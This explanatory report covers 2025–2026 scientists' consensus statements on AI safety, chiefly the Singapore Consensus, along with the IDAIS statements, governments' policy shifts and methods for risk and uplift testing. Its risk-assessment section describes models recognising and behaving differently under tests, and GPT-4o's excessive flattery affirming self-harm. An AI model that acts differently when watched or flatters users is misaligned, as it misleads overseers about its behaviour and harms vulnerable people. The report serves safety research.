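# Scientists' consensus statements on AI safety research priorities in 2025

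## What was the international AI safety agenda, and which governments stepped back in 2025?

In scientists' consensus statements on AI safety, groups of researchers state their shared views on the dangers of advanced AI and what to do about them. Some are research agendas, which are structured lists of problems the researchers want studied. Others are appeals to governments. The main research agenda is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 and was rewritten in 2026. The main series of appeals comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. Each meeting ends with a signed statement.

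The 2025 documents appeared while some governments were backing away from AI safety promises they had made two years earlier. The United States retreated furthest. Within nine months it cancelled its main executive order on AI safety, refused to sign a summit declaration, rewrote its safety institute's mission and told the United Nations that it rejected global governance of AI. The United Kingdom also refused to sign the declaration and renamed its institute, but kept running the largest joint scientific project of the period. Most other governments kept their positions, and a few became more active.

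### Terms

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These include chatbots, image generators and agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. AI safety research is the study of how to find, measure and reduce the harm AI systems may do.

Misuse and loss of control come up repeatedly in the statements. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a weapon. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. To guard against misuse, developers can restrict access to dangerous capabilities, and governments can better protect the likely targets. In loss of control, the danger comes from the system itself, so its developers need ways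 to predict, check and stop what it does.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce such risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that these bodies vary widely. Some focus on privacy, bias and abusive imagery, and others on catastrophes such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure. Britain and the United States built new government organisations that test companies' models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, while Canada, France and India linked existing institutions.

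### What governments had built by the end of 2024

The agenda began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The United States and China both signed the resulting declaration. The signatories wrote that many AI risks are international and so "best addressed through international cooperation", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. They singled out the most capable, or "frontier", models and named dangers including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at about the same time.

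A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to have their institutes work together, which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

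The third piece was a shared account of the evidence. The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers keep full discretion over the text and make no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say the report is meant to ease an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave their people exposed.

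Very little of this was binding. The Seoul promises were voluntary, the network had no powers, and no government had to act on the Report. Binding rules came from individual jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In the United States, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. A government can revoke such an order, but its only way to step back from a voluntary declaration is to decline to sign the next one.

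### What the United States and Britain did in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated policy and required officials to review everything done under the old order. Of the changes in 2025, the revocation most clearly ended an existing measure, because the reporting duty had no other legal basis. The safety institute, which the Department of Commerce had set up within its standards agency, remained in place.

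The next summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", but the United States and Britain did not. Euronews (2025) reported that the two countries objected to the text's lack of substance, not to AI safety. This matches Britain's explanation that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address hard questions of national security. However, it does not fit the American explanation well, since Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (Gizmodo, *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty*).

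Signing in Paris did not show that a government still supported the safety agenda from Bletchley, because the text required so little that a government could sign without giving anything up. The French hosts had moved the summit's focus away from safety. They had dropped the word from its name, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies and researchers presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city, and the organisers put the discussion of Bengio's new Report in a back room. The G7 group of rich democracies also shifted over these years from concern about safety to what an analysis in Lawfare calls "prosperity-focused messaging".

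On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship in the name of security. Its new tasks included testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems, and resisting what he considered needless foreign regulation of American products.

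After they were renamed, the British and American institutes both dropped or played down some subjects but kept testing models. CAISI kept its predecessor's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The narrower British remit does not look much like a retreat from the Bletchley agenda, since the dangers that ministers kept are largely the ones the Bletchley governments had put first. Bengio's team similarly narrowed the second edition of the Report, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and nobody took that as a withdrawal. The American change went deeper because it altered the institute's international role. The institute had helped to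 found an international network, but it now had orders to guard against other countries' rules. In December 2025 the network's members also dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The United States stated its position most plainly on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". His objection was to a kind of institution and left room for cooperation on particular dangers. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system.

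The United States also left the joint scientific work, though later and more quietly. Its Department of Commerce had appeared in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition, published in February 2026, but declined to endorse the final version, as Bengio confirmed, and gave no public reason. The loss was mostly symbolic because the Report never depended on American money or staff, but the country with most of the leading AI developers no longer backed the shared account of the risks.

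### What carried on

The rest of the panel stayed. The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, for a total of 32 members, down from 33 the year before. The countries include China, India, Japan, France, Brazil and Britain. Staff of Britain's renamed AI Security Institute also run the Report's secretariat together with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and a British minister wrote one of the forewords. This suggests that Britain still supported the agenda even though it refused to sign one declaration.

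Singapore's government stayed involved and took the initiative. In April 2025, without waiting for the next summit, which India was to host in early 2026, it convened researchers for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI reasoned that the vigorous debate over how to keep AI safe called for technical research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". The best-known scientists' statement of 2025 was therefore a government project from the start, which weakens the idea that scientists stepped in where governments had left.

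The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, the most substantial legal obligations of their kind anywhere, took effect in August 2025. But the European Commission had announced in February 2025 that it would drop a proposed directive on AI liability, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report. The postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act closest to the Bletchley agenda.

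China's official engagement grew during the same months. A group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February and described it as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. (MIRI date its founding to June 2025, but Singer and colleagues describe the February launch in detail.) The association mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not itself test models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with China as its sponsor.

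The American position also changed. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China agreed in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety. By September, they were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

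### The main statements, October 2023 to October 2026

The numbers in the table measure different things. For the first four dialogues, they count the names printed under each statement in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The London text comes from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which gives no total. People contributed to the Singapore Consensus as individuals and did not sign it. *Strengthening global AI Safety* counts over 100 contributors from 11 countries in 2025, and Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts over 100 from 13 countries in 2026. The figures for the last two rows come from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) itself and from Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*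 (2026). A red line is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that its proponents want ruled out altogether.

| Date | Title | Convener | Signatories or contributors | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement | Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang | 19 signatories | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | IDAIS | 24 signatories | Red lines against AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
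| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice statement | Safe AI Forum, with the Berggruen Institute | 31 signatories | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety assurance frameworks, and funding for safety and verification research |
| April–May 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 edition | Government of Singapore | Over 100 contributors | Research on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release |
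| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai statement | Safe AI Forum, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 signatories | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | More than 200 people at launch | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
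| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Several hundred people at launch, then open to the public | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| April 2026 | IDAIS-London statement | Safe AI Forum, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | No total given | Joint prevention by states of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |
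| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | Government of Singapore | Over 100 contributors | The 2025 research areas, plus societal resilience: the capacity to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,171 signatories | US support for an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development |
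| October 2026 | Open letter on the containment of AI models | Researchers in AI and computer security | About 400 signatories from 34 countries | An international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents |

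## How was the Singapore Consensus written, and who took part?

The Singapore Consensus is much longer than most of the texts in the table above, which are short statements that people signed. A small team drafted the consensus, and the participants discussed and commented on it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, organised the work with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

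Singapore hosted a conference on AI in December 2023 that produced 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them about safety and governance. The second conference was meant to build on those questions and on the *International AI Safety Report*, and to set research priorities, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*.

### How the 2025 edition came about

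An Expert Planning Committee of eight academics shaped the programme. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo (2025), thanked them by name in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*. The members were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore; Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Max Tegmark of MIT, who also leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Bengio, Russell and Zhang had also helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023.

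The writers then assembled a consultation draft from research proposals in the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen earlier research agendas. They sent it to the committee and everyone who was going to attend. Starting from published proposals probably made agreement easier, because most of the ideas already had supporters. It also meant the document was unlikely to contain much new material.

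The meeting took place on 26 April 2025. IMDA had first planned it for 50 people, but Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) has 111 entries. They include OpenAI's head of safety systems, the lead of safe AI at Shanghai AI Lab, researchers from Tsinghua, MIT and Oxford, and a French specialist in evaluating AI systems. The timing probably helped attendance, since Singapore was also hosting the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference with some 8,500 participants.

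The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) gives the day's schedule. Bengio opened with a talk on the *International AI Safety Report* and future research. The participants then spent 90 minutes on developing trustworthy systems, an hour in small groups, 90 minutes on assessing risk and an hour on controlling AI after release. The three main sessions match the three parts of the finished document. The programme dates from 24 April, so the organisers had settled the outline before the meeting began.

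The 100 participants reviewed a draft and also sent written comments. Their five hours together were too short to write a research agenda, or even to discuss every item in one. The Singapore Conference on AI published the result on 8 May, only 12 days after the meeting, which also suggests that most of the text existed beforehand.

A version with a list of authors followed in June. The list has 88 entries but only 86 people, because two IMDA officials, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred, appear twice. The eight committee members come first. Lee, Wilfred and two researchers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, come next, out of alphabetical order. IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing.

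The agency also took the document to other governments. On 28 May Teo chaired a closed meeting of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations, where technical experts presented the three research areas. Teo's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025) reports that participants acknowledged the Consensus as important for future discussions. She had told the scientists in April that she hoped their work would serve as a bridge to this meeting. The organisers wrote for policymakers as well as researchers, although they left out policy research.

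### What it means to be a contributor

Contributing to the Consensus is a much weaker commitment than signing a statement. Participants did not vote, and nobody signed off on the individual items. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann note that contributors express their views "in their individual capacities" and do not necessarily speak for their organisations. Listed contributors took part and had the chance to comment, but they do not necessarily back every priority, and their employers are not committed to any.

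Some of those involved made stronger claims in public. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies had "sent people" to Singapore because they wanted to share their safety concerns. He also saw the meeting as proof that governments and technology companies agreed about safety. The companies' presence is some evidence of interest, since they could have chosen not to send staff. But it is weak evidence of what they will do, because none of them had to accept the text.

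The organisers also used the word "contributor" loosely. Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025), a page on the conference website, lists Hempleman as a contributor. She is an official of Britain's safety institute who worked on the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. The June author list omits her and at least two other participants, from the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the British company Faculty AI, so it is not a complete record of which organisations were at the meeting.

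The organisers sought agreement from the beginning. According to the Singapore Conference on AI, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" about which areas of technical research are important. A process with that aim tends to keep what most people accept and drop or soften what they dispute, so the number of contributors doesn't show how much they agree.

### Why policy research is out of scope

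Both editions cover only technical research that makes general-purpose AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. They exclude narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, and research on AI policy.

Limiting what the Singapore Consensus said about policy probably made it possible. A researcher in Beijing and one in San Francisco can agree that current tests are poor predictors of real-world behaviour, even if they disagree about export controls or licences for AI developers. Officials and company employees could also take part more easily, because a list of open scientific problems does not commit their employers to any rule.

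However, the restriction leaves out much of what determines whether AI is safe in practice. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable if they do not. The main report does not address how to create those incentives, which is a policy question.

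### What changed in 2026

The organisers called the 2025 text a living document and kept asking for comments. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA staff invited governments, companies and civil society to comment. In *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub announced an IMDA-supported workshop in Singapore to discuss what was working and what was missing. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, and Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues.

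The second full meeting ran from 17 to 19 May 2026, with the main conference on the last two days, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026). It was held to update the Consensus after a year in which companies had released many more AI agents and people had misused AI more often. As before, a small team revised the text using the new edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and recent research agendas, sent the draft to the committee and all the participants, and made several rounds of changes after written and spoken comments. The organisers took at least six weeks after the meeting to publish, compared with 12 days in 2025.

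The committee grew from eight members to 14 and became a steering committee. All eight original members stayed. The six new ones were:

- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI
- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA

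When Yao joined, the committee included all four scientists who had convened the first International Dialogue. The number of members from Chinese organisations rose from two to five, counting Tse. Lee was the first member from a government, and Meserole was the first from an industry body.

The document also gained a fourth main area, societal resilience, which had been part of the section on control. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. It covers practices that companies already use as well as open research problems, and it draws on rules and frameworks from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, so it includes some subjects that the main report avoids.

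A new note for policymakers sorts the research priorities into seven areas of policy:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

For each area, the note explains what is at stake, lists the research that experts consider most urgent and gives the section of the main report where it appears. On child protection, for example, it brings together research from five sections of the report. It describes the science in this area as fairly mature and the main obstacle as getting developers to adopt common standards. Casper and Mindermann still insist that the Consensus is "not a policy document", but by 2026 they were organizing its contents for policymakers.

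### Who was on the lists

The 2026 edition lists 120 people, including the steering committee, the writers and the secretariat, with an employer beside each name. The table sorts them by employer. A few classifications are debatable, such as counting the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, as part of government.

| Type of employer | People | Of these, at Chinese organisations | Examples |
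|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, think tanks and similar bodies | 42 | 4 | Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI, Brookings Institution |
| Universities and research institutes | 35 | 11 | National University of Singapore, Tsinghua, Mila, Shanghai AI Lab |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 20 | 2 | IMDA, EU AI Office, UN Development Programme |
| Major AI developers | 10 | 4 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei |
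| Other companies | 13 | 1 | Scale AI, RealAI, G42 |
| Total | 120 | 22 | |

Chinese participation was substantial. The list has one person each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI, a smaller company. It has five from Shanghai AI Lab, more than from any Western AI company. The others came from Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the state research academy and Concordia AI. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation shows contact between Chinese and foreign experts but is little evidence of the Chinese government's position.

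Anthropic had two people on the list, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had one each. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had none. Employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems were therefore a small part of the group, although they know most about how those systems behave before release. The industry also had some influence through the Frontier Model Forum's seat on the steering committee.

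The list names three government safety institutes, from Britain, Japan and South Korea, with four people between them. The EU AI Office, which does similar work, had one person. Singapore's own institute is harder to count. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the designated institute is the Digital Trust Centre, which works in partnership with IMDA. The centre is not listed under its own name, but IMDA is listed ten times, more than any other organisation.

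The same count is not possible for the first edition because the June 2025 list gives names without employers. Only about 30 of the 86 authors listed in 2025 reappear in 2026. All eight committee members returned, as did the two researchers and two IMDA officials listed after them, but most of the other contributors were new. For example, a different OpenAI researcher replaced the two from 2025. The 2026 edition is therefore mostly the work of the same leaders with a different group of commenters, rather than a second opinion from the people who discussed the first.

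### Was the US government there?

The 2026 list contains no US federal body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is not on it, but its counterparts in Britain, Japan and South Korea took part, as did India's IT ministry. The Americans on the list work for companies, universities and non-profits.

It is less clear whether the US government took part in 2025. Some press reports listed the American safety institute as a participant. Davies wrote of "leaders from 11 countries, including the US", which could mean officials or simply prominent people. The June author list doesn't settle this, because it gives no employers and omits some attendees. American officials may well have attended in April 2025, before the institute changed its name and mission in June. By 2026, the Consensus had the support of many American experts but no visible link to their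 government.

### How far scientists led the work

Scientists had most control over the content of the 2025 edition. Academics planned the programme, two researchers helped to lead the drafting, and the text came largely from existing research agendas. But Singapore's government decided to hold the meeting, made it part of its conference series, helped to coordinate the writing, published the result and presented it to ministers. MLex gave Singapore the main credit in the headline of *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), but noted that an expert committee had developed the text.

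As host, Singapore had its own interest in the outcome. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, delivered at the 2026 meeting, Teo (2026) said that the country could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would compete by offering an environment that people trust. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried that small countries were coming to depend on systems they could not inspect, and argued that together they could influence international norms. Her government was preparing to accredit private companies that test AI systems, a scheme that would benefit from the better testing methods called for in the Consensus. None of this shows that Singapore bent the scientific content, and safety researchers had wanted better tests long before the meeting.

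By 2026 the scientists were sharing control with more people. Ten of the 14 steering committee members still came from universities or research institutes, but only two of the seven people who coordinated the writing did. Of the other five, two came from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute had seven people on the full list, more than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined, and had organised the call to ban the development of superintelligence a few months earlier. Several of these staff are researchers themselves, so their employers do not make the text unscientific. Still, "scientist-led" fits the 2025 edition only if it refers to the content, and it fits the 2026 edition less well.

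## What AI risks does the Singapore Consensus want measured, and how?

The first research area in both editions of the Singapore Consensus is risk assessment, which means finding out how severe a possible harm would be and how likely it is. AI developers rely on risk assessments to decide whether to release a model, and some laws require them. Many developers have also set risk thresholds, which are levels of danger at which they have to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release.

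*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) called for better ways to measure misuse, loss of control and harm to society, which includes misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and damage to mental health. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) covered the same subjects with more urgency. By then, several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The 2026 edition warned that better tests of dangerous capabilities might be "critical on the timescale of several months".

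### Testing what a model can do

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that let researchers compare models. One popular benchmark measures how reliably a model completes software tasks that take human professionals from seconds to hours. Audits are broader and may combine benchmarks with hands-on testing and a review of the developer's methods. The examiners often come from outside the company.

Neither method is yet good at predicting what a model will do in ordinary use. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the top score, and developers sometimes game them. AI agents are also less reliable at real work than their scores suggest. Song and colleagues noted that tests of a model's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment. They wanted researchers to keep test materials secret and up to date, and to agree on standard procedures. The 2026 edition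 also calls for safety tests in many languages. It recommends that testers report the exact version of the system, the tools it had and what counted as success, because the same model can do much more with memory and web access.

Both editions distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or how readily it does it. Capability matters most for misuse, since a human user supplies the bad intention. Loss of control depends on both, because a system that could evade oversight is dangerous only if it sometimes tries to.

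Testers can miss dangerous capabilities and propensities, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's tests did not reveal that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Testers can get closer to the worst case by giving a model more tools or by studying a version that does not refuse requests, but no established method gives high confidence about what the worst case is. The Consensus therefore calls for ways to infer the existence of rare or hidden capabilities that testers have not managed to produce.

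### Whether a test measures the right thing

The 2025 edition has a separate section on metrology, the science of measurement. In it, Song and colleagues complain that AI risk assessments lack standard methods, precision and repeatability, and that they are often weak on three kinds of validity:

- **Internal validity** is about whether a result reflects the ability under test or a quirk of the test. A model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the skill.
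- **External validity** is about whether a result holds outside the test. A model may write good code in a short exercise and fail on a company's large, untidy program.
- **Construct validity** is about whether the test captures the abstract idea behind it. A model that gives a false answer may be deceiving the user or may simply be wrong, so counting false answers is a poor measure of deception.

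Better measurement would let regulators compare systems and set thresholds more precisely, and would reduce the need for large safety margins. The usual methods for quantifying risk come from insurance and work well for losses that have a price, but less well for risks that interact or build up across a whole society.

The 2026 edition no longer has a section on metrology. It discusses validity mainly in connection with a newer problem that the 2025 edition barely covered.

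### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently during a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the test has real consequences.

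The problem has already spoiled some safety tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 edition, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

To see how widespread the ability is, Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

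The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to. It did not measure how often they notice unprompted or change their behaviour as a result, so it cannot show how many existing test results are wrong. The measurement also had a validity problem, because about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations came from which model had produced the conversation. That should have made no difference, and the team had to correct for it.

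In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call for tests that are closer to real use and harder to game, and for monitoring during the tests. They do not know how reliably future systems will recognise even a well-designed test.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people with a task by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little danger. In the strongest design, researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so that any differences in skill and motivation between the groups are due to chance.

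In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know how much its model helps beginners with difficult practical work. It chooses a harmless stand-in task, repairing a broken sewing machine in one day. It recruits 100 beginners and randomly assigns 50 to use the model and the internet, and 50 to use only the internet. The company decided beforehand that an uplift of 15 percentage points would cross its risk threshold.

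In the model group 12 people succeed (24%), and in the control group 8 do (16%). The estimated uplift is 24 − 16 = 8 percentage points. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, the company calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 50) ≈ 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly −8 to +24 points. If the company repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true uplift.

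This interval includes both zero and 15, so the study has not shown that the model helps or that the uplift is below the threshold. The company could truthfully announce that it found "no statistically significant uplift", even though its data are compatible with an effect well above the level it considers dangerous.

More participants would help. If the success rates stayed the same, the results would be:

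| People in each group | 95% interval for the uplift | Shows that the model helps? | Rules out 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8 to 24 points | No | No |
| 200 | 0.2 to 15.8 points | Yes, barely | No |
| 500 | 3 to 13 points | Yes | Yes |

The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number, because a small study favours whichever side does not have to prove its case. If the company adds safeguards only when a study proves an uplift of 15 points, it can release the model unchanged after the study of 100 people. If it first had to rule out an uplift of that size, the company could not release the model on the same results.

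### What real uplift studies have found

Real studies have the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on biology laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to leading AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access either cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

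The trial was large for its kind, but the tasks were harder than the team had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit, since people with AI tended to get further through the steps. They concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory work. This finding applies to those models and those beginners, and is weak evidence about what a newer model would do.

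Many uplift studies are smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants. Several problems would remain even with thousands:

- **Limited coverage.** Researchers have to choose one or a few ways of doing a task. Finding no uplift on one route does not clear the others.
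- **Contaminated control groups.** AI is now part of many everyday tools, so it is hard to keep people away from it. Hong's team blocked AI services on the control group's devices, and four people still reported using them occasionally.
- **Changing models.** Developers update models during a study. Hong's participants gained access to two new ones partway through, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of tools.
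- **Changing users.** A safety decision often depends on how much a model will help people after they have had years to learn how to use it, but a study measures how well they use it now.

The people interviewed suggested shared libraries of test tasks and wanted developers to keep a fixed version of a model available throughout a study. These changes would make results easier to compare, but they would not show how closely a test resembles the real danger, which depends partly on the setting. The beginners in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) worked on written questions and computer tasks, where a model can supply much of the answer. In Hong's laboratory, people also needed manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

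*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for descriptive uplift studies as an alternative to those that seek a yes-or-no answer. In descriptive studies, researchers watch how people work with AI, and statistical power matters less. These studies can show where a model helps people and where it misleads them, but a developer with a numerical threshold still needs an estimate precise enough to compare with it.

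### Who decides when a risk is too high

Both editions ask for research on risk thresholds without setting any themselves. They also suggest that rival companies and countries could share them.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon show how a developer can turn a vague threshold into a rule. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for simulated attacks with four kinds of weapon, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The rule, set in advance, required that using the model improve scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who used it from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. The model met the rule for one kind of weapon, but no longer met it when Amazon added safeguards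 and tested again.

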